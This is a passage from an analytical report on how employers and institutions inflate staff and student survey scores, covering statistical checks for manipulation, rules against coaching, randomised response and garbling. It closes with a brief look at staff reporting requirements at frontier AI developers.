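There is much more research on a related problem, inflation in managers' ratings of their staff. *Where All the Children Are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1997) combined 22 studies with a total sample of 57,775. Ratings that would affect pay or promotion were on average a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings made for research or for the employee's development. The gap was larger when practising managers rated their real subordinates than in artificial settings. Jawahar and Williams reported that about half of the individual studies had found no such effect, so any single comparison of resident surveys could also mislead.

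K-12 Dive, a trade publication, describes a study by Jason Grissom and Susanna Loeb in which 100 school principals in Miami-Dade County rated their teachers both with and without consequences attached. The principals were generous both times, but rated more teachers ineffective when there were no consequences. These results show that consequences change people's judgements, but the size of the effect may not carry over to staff surveys, because a principal has to face the teacher afterwards, unlike a resident filling in an anonymous form.

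### The range the evidence allows

For medical residents, who lose personally if their programme does, the evidence is consistent with anything from no inflation to about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The two American comparisons that used the wellness scale both show a raw gap of 0.3 to 0.4 points. Some of that gap is probably due to timing, method and who answered, so the likeliest range seems to be 0.1 to 0.3, although this is a judgement rather than an estimate from data. The figure for managers' ratings, a third of a standard deviation, would be about 0.2 points on this scale. Inflation could be higher than the upper end of the range, because residents had been told that their wellness answers would not count.

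No comparable measurement exists for the NHS and federal surveys. Average inflation is probably smaller there because individual staff have less at stake than residents do, but inflation in a single team under a determined manager could be far above the average.

Even a little inflation would matter to NHS trusts, because their scores are close together. A gap of 0.2 on the five-point scale is equivalent to 0.5 on the NHS scale of 0 to 10. A fifth of that, 0.1, made a difference of about 20 places on a single measure in the earlier invented example. None of the studies above could have detected an effect that small. A randomised test could, but if answers vary as much as they do on the wellness scale, it would need about 3,500 respondents in each half, or roughly four trusts with 4,000 staff each. NHS England would also have to keep its promise to leave the second half's answers out of the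 trusts' scores.

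## Statistical signs of manipulation

Most regulators will have no audit measure. At best, they will have the employer's own survey data, including the individual answers and when each arrived. An analyst can look for signs of manipulation by comparing these data with what an honest survey would probably have produced, but honest surveys also produce odd patterns.

| Check | What the analyst computes | Effect of manipulation | Innocent cause that looks the same |
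|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | This year's change against the employer's past changes | An unusually large rise | New leaders, or chance in a small workforce |
| Small spread | Standard deviation of answers within a team | Critical answers disappear | The team really does agree |
| Repeated answers | Longest run of one answer; share of questions on which two people match | Uniform or near-identical forms | Contented or bored staff |
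| Selective gains | Rise on scored questions minus rise on related unscored ones | Only the scored questions improve | Managers fixed what the survey scores |
| Bunching | Employers just above a threshold against those just below | Too many just above | An honest last push |
| Bursts | Responses per hour or per network address | Many favourable forms arrive together | A team meeting or a reminder |
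| Outside records | Survey score against the score that resignations or complaints would predict | The score is too good | Unhappy staff have already left |

### Jumps in the score

The usual way to judge a jump is to divide it by the variation that is normal for that employer:

*z* = (this year's change − average past change) / standard deviation of past changes

Some staff at the Chemical Safety Board complained of pressure in 2017, and the agency is a useful test case because its numbers are public. Government Executive reported figures that imply about 38 respondents, but the Office of Personnel Management's *2017 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey* (2017) counts 32 respondents among 36 staff, the same 89% response rate.

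The 22-point gain was on the global satisfaction index, which reached 70, according to Government Executive's *The 6 Agencies Where Employee Happiness Has Improved the Most* (2017). The index's four questions cover the job, the pay, the organisation and whether the respondent would recommend it. In the Chemical Safety Board's 2016 results, the share of positive answers averages 48% across the four questions.

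With 32 respondents, a rise of 22 percentage points corresponds to about seven people. Seven people may have changed all four of their answers, or a larger number may have changed one or two each, about 28 of the 128 answers in total. Turnover could also have caused the rise, if seven satisfied people had replaced seven dissatisfied ones.

An analyst might then ask whether the rise exceeds the sampling error. The standard formula is:

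standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*] × √[(*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1)]

Here *p* is the share of positive answers, *n* the number of respondents and *N* the number of staff. The second factor, the finite population correction, falls to zero as *n* approaches *N*. The Office of Personnel Management seems to apply it. Its *2018 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey* report for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, where 77 of 94 staff responded, gives a margin of error of 5 points. The formula gives the same figure with the correction and 11 points without it.

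The CSB's rise of 22 points between 2016 and 2017 is well above the formula's margin of about 7 points, but the formula is the wrong test when nearly all staff responded. Sampling error measures how much the missing people might have altered the result, and only three were missing in 2016 and four in 2017. Even if the three had all been satisfied and the four all dissatisfied, satisfaction among the whole staff would have risen by about 10 points. The answers therefore did become more favourable, but pressure, reform or turnover could each explain the change.

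A better yardstick is how much the agency's results usually move. The longest published series is for a related index, employee engagement.

| Year | Engagement index | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 63 | |
| 2013 | 52 | −11 |
| 2014 | 55 | +3 |
| 2015 | 44 | −11 |
| 2016 | 58 | +14 |
| 2017 | 79 | +21 |

The four changes before 2017 average about −1, with a standard deviation of 12, which puts the 2017 rise 1.8 standard deviations above the average. After allowing for the small number of earlier changes, a rise this large would occur about one time in ten if 2017 had been an ordinary year for the agency. The CSB was so volatile that a jump of 21 points was not extraordinary. But its ordinary years included real upheavals, so the one-in-ten figure does not mean that pure chance could easily have produced the rise.

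Other agencies have also had big swings. In 2017 satisfaction rose by 18 points at the Commission on Civil Rights, where 16 people responded. The next year, changes at agencies with at least 100 employees ranged from a 14-point rise to a 20-point fall, according to Government Executive's *The Agencies With the Biggest Gains—And Losses—in Employee Happiness* (2018). Even the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a mid-size agency, fell by 25 points on the score calculated by the Partnership for Public Service (2018).

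Swings within an agency can be even larger. At the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, satisfaction in the general manager's office rose from 52 to 84 in 2018. It fell from 47 to 39 in the technical director's office, while the agency's overall score stayed at 48.

The Chemical Safety Board's scores jumped again in 2023, by 28 points on satisfaction and 29 on engagement. The board credits its new leadership in *CSB Has Largest Gains in Three Key Areas Among Very Small Agencies* (2024). If that is right, reform can produce a larger jump than the one in 2017, so the size of a jump cannot show whether managers coached their staff or treated them better.

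The check also misses some manipulation. An employer that inflates its score by the same amount every year shows a jump only in the first year, or no jump if it has done so since its first survey.

### A tested method from Chicago

*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) presents a method for detecting teachers who changed their pupils' answers on multiple-choice tests. The data include every answer that Chicago pupils in grades three to seven gave between 1993 and 2000, in more than 40,000 classes. A class counted as suspect only if it showed two signs at once.

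The first sign was a large gain in one year followed by a small gain, or a loss, in the next. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same subject, grade and year, and computed:

fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

The second sign was an unusual pattern of answers, identified by combining four measures: how unlikely the class's least likely block of identical answers was, how similar pupils' answers were overall, how unevenly that similarity was spread across the questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right. In one suspect class, more than half of the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test. Their scores rose sharply that year and fell the next.

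Since honest classes sometimes show both signs by chance, Jacob and Levitt subtracted the number they would expect:

cheating classes = classes with both signs − (all classes × share of honest classes with the first sign × share of honest classes with the second)

Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition required a class to be in the top 5% on both signs. If the signs were unrelated, 0.25% of classes would meet it by chance. On a typical test about 1.1% did, so roughly three-quarters or more of those classes had probably cheated. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classes each year.

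They also tested the method by tampering with real answer sheets. They corrected a block of consecutive answers to imitate crude tampering, and answers scattered at random to imitate careful tampering. For comparison, they simulated a very good teacher whose pupils made the same gains honestly.

| Answers changed | Crude tampering caught | Careful tampering caught | Good teachers wrongly flagged |
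|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for a quarter of the class | Under 4% | Under 2% | About 1% |
| 6 for half of the class | Over 50% | Over a third | Under 3% |
| 9 for the whole class | About 90% | About 90% | Nearly 40% |

The method therefore misses most small-scale cheating and wrongly flags many of the best teachers, although honest gains as large as those in the last row are very rare. When Jacob and Levitt shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, the method detected no cheating, which suggests that it does not create the pattern it is meant to detect.

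Only some of this applies to staff surveys. A survey has no right answers, and an anonymous one cannot be used to track the same people from year to year. A gain that disappears is also weaker evidence in a survey, because morale can collapse within a month, whereas pupils who have learned long division can usually still do it the following year. The CSB's rise in 2017 and fall in 2018 would have fitted this pattern, but so would a good year followed by a bad one, without any manipulation.

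A bigger limitation is that the method detects only altered forms. Jacob and Levitt did not expect it to catch teachers who taught to the test or gave pupils extra time. Coached employees fill in their own forms, each a little differently, so an employer that forged questionnaires would be much more likely to be caught than one that hinted at the answers.

### Patterns in the answers

If a manager's hint works mainly on critics, the spread of answers within a team will shrink. Suppose ten people rate their manager from 1 to 5, and their honest answers are 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The average is 3.7 and the standard deviation 1.16. If the four lowest move up to 4 after the hint, the average rises to 4.3 and the standard deviation falls to 0.48. A common index of agreement compares the variance with that of people who choose among the five options at random, which is 2:

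agreement = 1 − (variance of the answers / 2)

In the example it rises from 0.33 to 0.88. It would have risen by the same amount if the manager had dealt with whatever was annoying those four people.

High averages also limit the spread of scores. On a five-point scale, a team that averages 4.5 can have a standard deviation of up to about 1.3, but one that averages 4.9 cannot exceed about 0.6. Analysts should therefore compare a team only with others of similar size and average. Even then, the check works only if the hint affects people unequally. If the hint raised everyone's score by the same amount, the spread would not change, and if only half of the team complied, the spread could widen.

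*Straight-lining* means choosing the same option for question after question. Analysts measure it by the longest run of identical answers. It is most informative where identical answers contradict each other, as in the NHS survey, which asks on the same scale how often staff have "unrealistic time pressures" and how often they have a choice in how they do their work. A nurse who answers "always" to both may be telling the truth, but if nearly everyone on a ward does so, they probably have not read the questions. Identical answers to nine positive statements about a manager are much less informative, since a contented employee can honestly agree with all of them.

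Straight-lining, or giving the same answer to every question, is more often a sign of boredom than of manipulation. Bored staff who tick the middle option throughout will pull a good score down. The pattern is more suspicious if the uniform answers are favourable and come mainly from a few teams.

To find copied forms, an analyst can compare every pair of respondents:

match = questions they answered identically / questions they both answered

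If two colleagues had an even chance of agreeing on each of 30 questions, independently, they would match on all 30 about once in a billion times. Real answers are not independent, because someone who likes her manager tends to give good marks throughout, so full matches are far more common. They are especially common on short questionnaires. If 500 people in a US agency answer the ten required questions and 4% of them answer "agree" to all of them, those 20 people produce 190 perfectly matching pairs without any copying.

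Jacob and Levitt found that in some classes, almost every pupil's test answers ended with the same run of letters, probably because the teacher had filled in the blanks or told pupils how to. They left this pattern out of their estimates, partly because a teacher could say she had taught pupils to guess that way. A manager whose staff all skip the same questions or choose the same neutral answer could have an equally good excuse.

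### Scored questions, thresholds and bursts

An employer that manipulates its score has no reason to bother with questions that do not count. The analyst can therefore calculate:

selective gain = (rise on scored questions − rise on unscored ones) − (the same difference at similar employers)

For example, the NHS survey asks staff whether their trust would act if they spoke up, and the answer counts towards the score for raising concerns. It also asks whether the trust acts on concerns that patients raise, but that answer apparently doesn't count towards any of the four scored measures. If a trust's result rises by 8 points on the first question and 1 point on the second, while both rise by 1 point at other trusts, the selective gain is 7 points. Managers could have coached staff on the scored question, or they could have set up a better system for staff concerns because the regulator was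 watching.

A trust's scores may be inflated even without a selective gain. At the CSB in 2017, engagement and a separate index of inclusion each rose by 21 points, almost as much as satisfaction. Real reform could produce such a broad gain, but so could generous answers to every question from staff who believed that a bad survey might close the agency.

Bunching is a pattern in the scores of a group of employers. Roughly equal numbers should score just above and just below a threshold. If 20 trusts finish very close to a boundary and 15 are on the better side, the probability of a split at least that favourable is about 2%. This cannot show which of the 15 trusts cheated, but bunching can help measure inflation across a group. Dee and colleagues used bunching near the pass marks to estimate inflation across New York's exams.

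People make honest efforts to meet response-rate thresholds. Under ACGME's 70% minimum, a director with 13 responses out of 20 has good reason to seek a fourteenth. Small numbers also leave gaps between possible response rates. A programme with ten trainees can have a rate of 60% or 70%, but nothing in between. An analyst who did not allow for these gaps might mistake them for signs of misconduct.

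Bursts of submissions are easy to find because survey software records the time and often the network address. If 12 of a ward's 18 responses arrive within the same hour of an eight-week survey, they were not submitted independently. However, a ward that sets aside time for the survey, as the NHS guidance allows, will produce the same burst. Responses from different computers may also show the same network address, because a hospital's computers can share one outward address.

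The burst is more suspicious if its answers are more favourable than the rest. If the 12 answers in the burst average 4.5 and the other six average 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.9 in each group, the gap is about 2.2 times its standard error. That is suggestive for one ward and would be strong evidence if it recurred in twenty. It would still not prove that a manager had stood over the staff as they answered, because the people at the meeting might all work the day shift and have an easier job than those who missed it.

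The Wall Street Journal applied a similar check to Glassdoor, where staff review their employers anonymously. It used long-term ratings of 8,500 companies with at least 100 reviews each, according to Fortune (2019). BenefitsPRO's *Companies fudging Glassdoor ratings to win talent* (2019) reported that the ratings of more than 400 companies jumped after a surge of positive reviews in a single month, which is about one company in 20 if all of them were among the 8,500. LAist's *Not as transparent as advertised* names SpaceX, Slack and LinkedIn among the companies whose ratings jumped.

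These spikes suggest that companies solicited reviews, but they do not show whether an employer asked, for example, all its staff for honest reviews or only the happiest for good ones. Fortune says only that pressure on employees may explain some of the spikes.

Chicago Booth's *Love It or Hate It?* describes research on more than 188,000 reviews from 2013 to 2016, which compared reviews that people volunteered with reviews they wrote to get access to more of a website. The volunteers were 4 percentage points more likely to give five stars and 1 point more likely to give one star. This suggests that a neutral request should bring in more moderate opinions, so it would not easily explain a burst made up almost entirely of five-star reviews. The inference is tentative, because an employer's request may work differently from a website's prompt.

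### Outside records

The last check uses evidence from outside the survey. An analyst can use data from many employers to predict each one's score from its resignations, sickness absence and complaints, and then see which scores are too good:

unexplained score = actual score − predicted score

The CSB again shows how hard it is to interpret staff departures alongside satisfaction scores. The number of its investigators fell from 20 to 12 at around the time of the disputed survey, according to SEJ's *Loss of Investigators Slows Key Federal Chemical Safety Agency*. People also leave an agency because the government has proposed to abolish it, whatever they think of their managers, so heavy departures don't necessarily contradict high satisfaction.

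Departures can raise an employer's score without anyone who stays becoming happier. If 17 of 36 staff are satisfied, the score is 47%. If eight of the dissatisfied staff then resign and nobody replaces them, the score rises to 61%. A score that rises along with resignations is therefore a reason to find out who left.

The number of whistleblower reports is also ambiguous, because a high number may mean that an employer behaves badly or that its staff trust the reporting system. A low number is not good evidence of good conduct where staff are afraid to report. In 2016, 34% of Chemical Safety Board respondents agreed that they could disclose a suspected violation without fear of reprisal, and 53% disagreed.

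Departing employees have less to fear in exit interviews, although some want a good reference. They also tend to be unhappier than those who stay, so a gap between their answers and the survey results is normal. A sudden widening of that gap in the year the survey score jumped would be stronger evidence of manipulation. Public reviews such as those on Glassdoor are a poor substitute for exit interviews, since employers have a reason to manipulate them too.

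### What the NHS survey operator checks

The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *Technical Guide to the 2025 Staff Survey Data* (2025) describes how contractors and the Centre clean the answers. Contractors generally treat a question as unanswered if a respondent ticks two options where only one is allowed. The Centre then removes impossible values, such as a 4 on a question with three options. It also deletes answers to questions the respondent should have skipped, such as one about reporting the last violent incident when the respondent has not recorded any violence.

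These steps catch mistakes, but the guide's description of data cleaning mentions no check for duplicate questionnaires, straight-lining or suspicious timing. The Centre's other known checks, on staff lists and undelivered emails, concern who receives the survey. It may run further checks that it does not publish, and each respondent's unique login already makes duplicates difficult. Because the Centre receives the individual answers from every trust, it could run most of the checks on spread and repetition with little extra work.

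### How much a flag proves

Suppose a regulator ran one of these checks on 200 NHS trusts. Nobody knows how accurate it would be, so take the middle row of the Chicago simulation as a guide and assume that it catches half of the manipulators and wrongly flags 3% of honest trusts. The share of flags that are correct is:

correct flags = *sm* / [*sm* + *f*(1 − *m*)]

Here *m* is the share of trusts that manipulate, *s* the share of manipulators caught and *f* the share of honest trusts flagged.

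| Trusts that manipulate | Manipulators flagged | Honest trusts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 200 (1%) | 1 | About 6 | 14% |
| 10 of 200 (5%) | 5 | About 6 | 47% |
| 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 | About 5 | 81% |

There is no well-known proven case of coaching on the NHS survey, so a regulator has little reason to assume the last row applies. In the first two rows, most flagged trusts are innocent. Publishing the names of flagged trusts would be unfair to the innocent ones and might also teach other trusts to avoid large improvements.

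Running more checks produces more false accusations if a single flag is enough to accuse a trust. With seven independent checks that each wrongly flag 3% of honest trusts, about 19% of honest trusts would fail at least one. Requiring two flags reduces false accusations but misses more manipulators. If 10 trusts manipulate, and two independent checks each catch half of them, only two or three manipulators would fail both. Fewer than one in a thousand honest trusts would fail both, so about 94% of the double flags would be correct.

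Statistical checks on staff surveys are rarely independent. A manager who has really improved a team's working life will produce a sharp rise in scores, a smaller spread and more uniform answers, all in the same year, so the three flags together are little more evidence of manipulation than one alone. A regulator would learn more by combining checks with different innocent explanations, such as a check for gains mainly on the scored questions and a check for many unusually favourable forms submitted within a short period.

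For disciplinary cases, Jacob and Levitt suggest a stricter test, such as requiring that a class lose most of its gain the following year. This would protect good teachers but let more cheats escape. In a staff survey, the same test would delay any action by a year and could punish an employer where staff morale had really risen and then fallen.

The alternative is to use a flag to decide where to look. Chicago did this in the mid-1980s, as Jacob and Levitt recount. The researcher Perlman identified 23 suspect schools, partly from erasures and unusual score increases, and chose 17 others for comparison. Pupils at all 40 then took another form of the test under tighter control, and the suspect schools did much worse than the others. In a staff survey, an outsider could similarly take an audit measure of the flagged teams and ask whether anybody had told them what to say.

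## Rules and survey methods that resist pressure

A regulator can run statistical checks for inflated scores after a survey. It can also try to prevent inflation by forbidding managers to influence answers or by designing the survey so that their influence has less effect.

### Bans on coaching

ACGME keeps its survey questions from programme directors and publishes no samples. This makes it harder to rehearse residents on the exact wording, but does little to prevent other coaching or pressure. ACGME publishes the topics, AAIM supplies slides that explain the terms, and a director can remind residents that accreditation is at stake without having seen the questions. ACGME's FAQs for programmes and its survey page contain no rule against coaching, though it may have one elsewhere in its policies.

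The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *2026 NHS Staff Survey Guidance for Contractors* (2026) contains no explicit ban on steering answers. It relies mainly on confidentiality and on standard procedures, such as using an outside contractor and template invitations. Under the guidance, trusts should encourage managers to discuss confidentiality with staff using scripted replies, which make improvising less likely but cannot prevent it.

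The NHS Staff Survey's FAQs suggest that trusts could provide "champions" or volunteers to help staff understand and answer the questions, particularly staff who struggle with written English. Some staff might not take part without this help, but they may then be answering with someone their employer chose sitting beside them.

### The Kingston case

The clearest British ban applies to the National Student Survey, which asks final-year undergraduates across the UK about their courses. Regulators, league tables and prospective students all use the results. Like medical residents, the students surveyed have a shared stake in the results, because a poor one could make their degrees look less valuable.

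In 2008 a senior lecturer in psychology at Kingston University made this argument to students. *Students urged to inflate national survey marks to improve job options* (Newman, 2008) reported that she told them nobody would want to employ them if Kingston came bottom. If they thought something deserved a four out of five, they should "give it a five because that's what everybody else is doing". Somebody recorded her, and several students reportedly complained to the vice-chancellor.

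Kingston University's *Statement in response to National Student Survey complaint* (2008) expressed regret, described the incident as isolated and promised an agreed script for future surveys. According to the university, its earlier messages had made clear that staff should encourage honesty and not try to influence answers. If so, the instruction did not prevent the breach, which came to light only through a recording. Neither the statement nor Newman's article, published a day later, mentions a penalty, though the funding council then responsible for the survey would have made any decision after that.

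Newman also described two cases that involved more than one lecturer. Staff at London Metropolitan University's business school were told to show students a slide saying that their answers would affect the university's reputation and their own award. The vice-chancellor of Anglia Ruskin University wrote to all staff about making students aware of the link between their marks and the perceived value of their degrees. Neither message asked for a particular answer, so a ban limited to explicit coaching would not have covered either.

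### The current rules on student surveys

The Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, now manages the survey, and its rules forbid much more than explicit coaching. Its *National Student Survey 2026* (2025) defines inappropriate influence as any activity that may encourage students to give something other than their true opinion. Whether influence is inappropriate depends on how students perceive it, regardless of the speaker's intent. Several of the forbidden practices resemble things that have happened, or that employers may do, in staff surveys.

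| Forbidden in the student survey | Nearest equivalent in a staff survey |
|---|---|
| Drawing attention to the consequences of negative answers | Chemical Safety Board staff heard that poor scores might endanger the agency |
| Encouraging students to avoid a point on the scale | A Chicago principal told teachers to avoid neutral answers |
| Explaining what the questions mean | AAIM encourages programme directors to explain terms |
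| Standing or sitting beside students as they answer | NHS champions may help staff answer |

Universities may still give students factual information about how the results are used, provided they consider how students will take it. The warning at the Chemical Safety Board may have been accurate, so it would have been a borderline case under this rule.

The ban on explanations removes the easiest way for help to turn into coaching, but it leaves honest misunderstandings uncorrected. According to the Office for Students' *National Student Survey* page, the questions have been through cognitive testing, in which researchers ask people how they understand the wording, and students may interpret them as they wish. ACGME would need clearer questions before it could copy this rule, because many surgical residents had trouble understanding the ones it used in 2009.

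The Office for Students acts if influence probably occurred and could have materially affected the results. It can suppress the results, publish the previous year's instead, survey some of the students again at the university's expense, or audit the university's procedures the following year. Suppression is a weak penalty for a course that would have scored badly, and the previous year's figures might make the course look better than it is. A new survey is a better remedy because it removes the benefit of the influence and costs the university money.

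Some of the procedure would work badly for employees. The regulator normally asks the university to investigate itself, through a senior person who can act independently of those accused, although it can commission an outside investigation where there is a conflict of interest. If a chief executive had started the campaign, few of her subordinates could investigate it independently. The regulator also ignores anonymous complaints unless the evidence seems significant enough. That rule would be harder on employees, who have to go on working for the employer they complain about, than on students, who may be about to leave the university.

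It is hard to tell how well the ban works. The funding council investigated 30 claims in seven years, some of them about staff filling in responses themselves, according to Times Higher Education's *NSS manipulation claims ‘raise questions’ about data reliability*. Researchers told the magazine that these cases were probably part of a wider problem. The council replied that a handful of allegations a year, all about specific courses, was not evidence of a wider problem. The magazine also reported that the council kept the names of the accused universities secret, which protects the innocent but weakens the deterrent.

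The Office for Students has not suppressed any results for inappropriate influence in the past two years, according to its *NSS 2025 quality update* and *National Student Survey 2026* (2026). This may be because universities are obeying the rules, or because staff have learned to hint when they aren't being recorded.

Letting the organisation under review choose whether to promote the survey may not lower the response rate much. In 2026 universities in England had that choice, while those in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were expected to promote it. The response rate was 72.0% in England and between 69.6% and 72.5% in the other three countries. This is weak evidence, because many English universities probably promoted the survey anyway. ACGME, which leaves all reminders to the programmes, could send them itself and so remove one occasion for pressure.

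### Confidentiality and anonymity

An answer is anonymous if nobody can trace it to a person, and confidential if somebody could but has promised not to reveal who gave it. In messages for trusts to pass on, the NHS Staff Survey (2026) describes answers as "completely confidential and anonymous", but strictly speaking they are only confidential. Every response has a unique code, and the contractor, unlike the trust, can combine the answers with details such as the respondent's name, directorate and staff group.

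The codes prevent duplicate responses and let the contractor remind only those who have not answered and report results by department. A truly anonymous survey would lose most of these benefits. Still, the organisers would do better to explain how their survey differs from an anonymous one, because a nurse who notices her personal login may stop believing the rest of the message.

Confidentiality stops a manager from punishing an individual for her answer, provided that the contractor keeps its promise and staff believe it. The manager can still make a speech before the survey or blame the whole team for a poor result.

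Student survey data give a rough idea of how much privacy affects answers. In 2026, telephone respondents were on average 1 percentage point more positive than online respondents, and at most 5 points more positive on any question. Speaking to an interviewer may make people slightly kinder, though the students who chose the telephone may also have differed from those who answered online. An interviewer has no power over the student, so a manager in the room with staff could have a much larger effect.

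### Why small groups get no results

The NHS survey withholds results for any group with fewer than ten responses because they can expose individual respondents, as the Chemical Safety Board's results might have done. The Coordination Centre gives unreliability as a second reason. In a group of ten, one person changing her mind moves the share of positive answers by 10 points.

ACGME's threshold is much lower. A programme gets a report if at least four trainees are scheduled to answer and 70% of them do, so a report can contain the answers of only three people. For programmes with fewer than four trainees, ACGME combines several years of answers. This protects trainees better, but the programme has to wait at least three years for a report, and some of the trainees who complained will have left by then.

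A minimum group size of ten does not always protect respondents either, because a reader can sometimes subtract one group from another. Suppose one report shows 50% positive answers among 12 people in a department, and another shows 60% among the ten nurses in it. Both figures equal six positive answers, so neither of the two people who are not nurses answered positively. The Coordination Centre makes contractors responsible for preventing this kind of tracing when they break down written comments in several ways, and scores need the same care. If all ten people in a group give the same negative answer, the average also reveals how each of them answered.

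### Randomised response and hard garbling

Some complaints would identify the person who made them even in a large group, for instance if only one woman works for the supervisor in question. *Randomised response* protects the answer itself by adding randomness to it. Heath (2024), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, traces the idea to Warner's 1965 work.

In a simple version, each respondent secretly rolls a die before answering a sensitive question. If she rolls a six, she says "yes" whatever the truth is. Otherwise she answers honestly. A "yes" then proves nothing about her, but the analyst knows roughly how many sixes to expect and can subtract them. The method fails if people do not follow the instructions, and someone with no complaint may be unwilling to say she has one just because she rolled a six.

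*Hard garbling* leaves this step to a computer. Staff answer normally, and the software changes a fixed share of the "no" answers to "yes" at random. If *t* is the share of staff who actually said "yes" and *g* is the share of "no" answers that the software changes, then:

recorded "yes" share = *t* + *g*(1 − *t*)

Rearranging this gives the true share:

*t* = (recorded share − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

Suppose 500 employees answer the question "Did a manager suggest how you should answer this survey?" and the software changes 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". It records 140 "yes" answers, or 28%. The true share is (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 10%, or 50 people. The other 90 recorded complaints come from the 450 people who said "no". If a manager obtained the file, only 50 of the 140 apparent complainants in it, about 36%, would have really complained.

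More garbling protects people better but makes the estimate less precise. Throughout the table, the true share is 10% and the 500 employees are treated as a random sample.

| "No" answers changed | Recorded "yes" share | Recorded complaints that are real | Margin of error for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100% | ±2.6 points |
| 10% | 19% | 53% | ±3.8 points |
| 20% | 28% | 36% | ±4.9 points |
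| 50% | 55% | 18% | ±8.7 points |

At a garbling rate of 20%, a survey needs about three and a half times as many respondents to be as precise as one with direct questions. Garbling therefore suits a few sensitive questions better than a whole score, particularly where employers' scores are close together. The software must change the answers before anyone can see them, and staff have to understand and trust that it does.

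### The experiment in Bangladesh

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested hard garbling with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, surveying 2,245 workers by telephone about threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by their direct supervisor. As they explain on VoxDev, they randomly assigned workers to direct questions or hard garbling, so a difference between the groups should be due to the method.

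| Behaviour | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Implied rate with garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | About 5.9% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | About 6.7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | About 14.4% |

With direct questions alone, the company would have missed roughly three-quarters of the physical harassment that workers were willing to report under garbling. The correction removes the answers that the software changed, so the increases do not include them.

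Garbling also makes a false accusation harder to trace, so the additional reports may not all be accurate. The three rates each rose by between 4 and 5 percentage points. Fear could explain that pattern, but so could a small, fixed share of workers carelessly answering "yes" once that answer seemed harmless. Fear is the more plausible explanation, given what a worker risks by accusing her supervisor.

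Boudreau and colleagues also tried two gentler ways of making workers feel safe. Neither building rapport with them nor removing the information about which team they belonged to had a significant effect overall. The second result matters for survey design because team information lets an employer find out how widespread a problem is. In this company, harassment was not confined to a few managers, and victims were often isolated within their teams, where a manager could most easily identify them from a direct answer.

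In the experiment, the company's senior managers wanted to know about harassment, and workers feared their supervisors. But in a survey that a regulator uses to hold an employer accountable, senior managers may prefer not to know, and staff may fear what the regulator will do.

Garbling makes a medical resident safer from her director, but it does not address the second fear, that her complaint could lose her an accredited training place. Suppose a survey changes 20% of "no" answers to "yes", and she gives an honest "yes" instead of a false "no". Her "no" would have had a one-in-five chance of being recorded as a "yes", so her honesty adds only 0.8 to the expected number of recorded complaints. But the analyst then divides by 0.8 to correct for the garbling, which restores the full effect. On average, her complaint harms the programme as much as it would have without garbling.

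### Parallel surveys

A regulator can reduce the shared stake only by reducing the consequences attached to at least some of the answers. One way is to run a second survey that carries no consequences and use it to audit the first. The NHS's National Quarterly Pulse Survey is a possible candidate because it repeats the annual survey's nine engagement questions.

The annual and quarterly surveys will differ in timing and in who answers, so a gap between their scores at a single trust means little on its own. Comparing the gaps across trusts is more useful. If the annual engagement score is 0.1 points higher than the quarterly one at most trusts but 0.5 points higher at one, a national change in mood cannot explain the extra 0.4 points. The regulator would still need to check whether different staff had answered the two surveys.

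Such a survey is useful only while it has no consequences. Once trusts know that a large gap between the two scores will lead to an inspection, they have a reason to raise both. Promising that answers will have no consequences may not be enough. ACGME told residents that their wellness answers would not affect accreditation, yet those answers were more favourable than the ones they gave their own hospital. An independent research body that never names the employers would be more credible, though the regulator could learn only how much inflation there is overall.

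### Asking staff whether anyone pressed them

The simplest addition to a survey is a question about pressure over the survey itself. The topics that AAIM lists for the ACGME survey include pressure to work more than 80 hours a week, but not this kind of pressure. Asking about it can reveal conduct that nobody has complained about, as it did with the surgical residents in 2009.

Questions about specific events are likely to work better than a general question about "pressure", a word people may understand differently. A survey could ask whether anybody suggested an answer, watched the respondent fill in the form or mentioned what a bad score would lead to. These questions are best asked after the respondent has submitted the other answers and can no longer change them. The NHS online survey already does this with its prize draw question.

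A few people will say "yes" by mistake or out of spite. If 1% do so everywhere, a trust with 2,000 respondents would have about 20 false reports, so a low overall figure proves little. But only about one in a thousand teams of 20 would have three or more false reports. A cluster like that would justify sending somebody from outside the trust to talk to the team.

Garbling would hide such a cluster. If 20% of "no" answers were changed to "yes", a team of 20 with no complaints would show about four on average, and one with three real complaints would show about six. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size. A regulator could garble the question to estimate how common pressure is across an employer, and offer staff a separate, confidential way to report a particular manager. Staff who want to protect their employer may not disclose pressure either way, and a manager who coaches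 staff on the main survey can also coach them on this question.

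## Where staff answers already count at AI developers

Nobody has yet had to apply such rules at a *frontier AI developer*, a company that builds the most capable AI models, because no known law requires one to survey its staff. Public summaries of the bills that members of the US Congress proposed in autumn 2026 mention outside testing and government approval of new models, but not staff surveys. The full text of a bill could still require them, though none of these bills has become law.

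California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which is in force, comes fairly close to making staff answers count. Large developers must give staff who work on the gravest risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, and may not retaliate against those who use it. But the channel cannot show how many staff kept quiet, which a survey question about raising concerns tries to measure.

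### The European survey indicator

The EU mentions staff surveys in a code that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the whole code by August 2025. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

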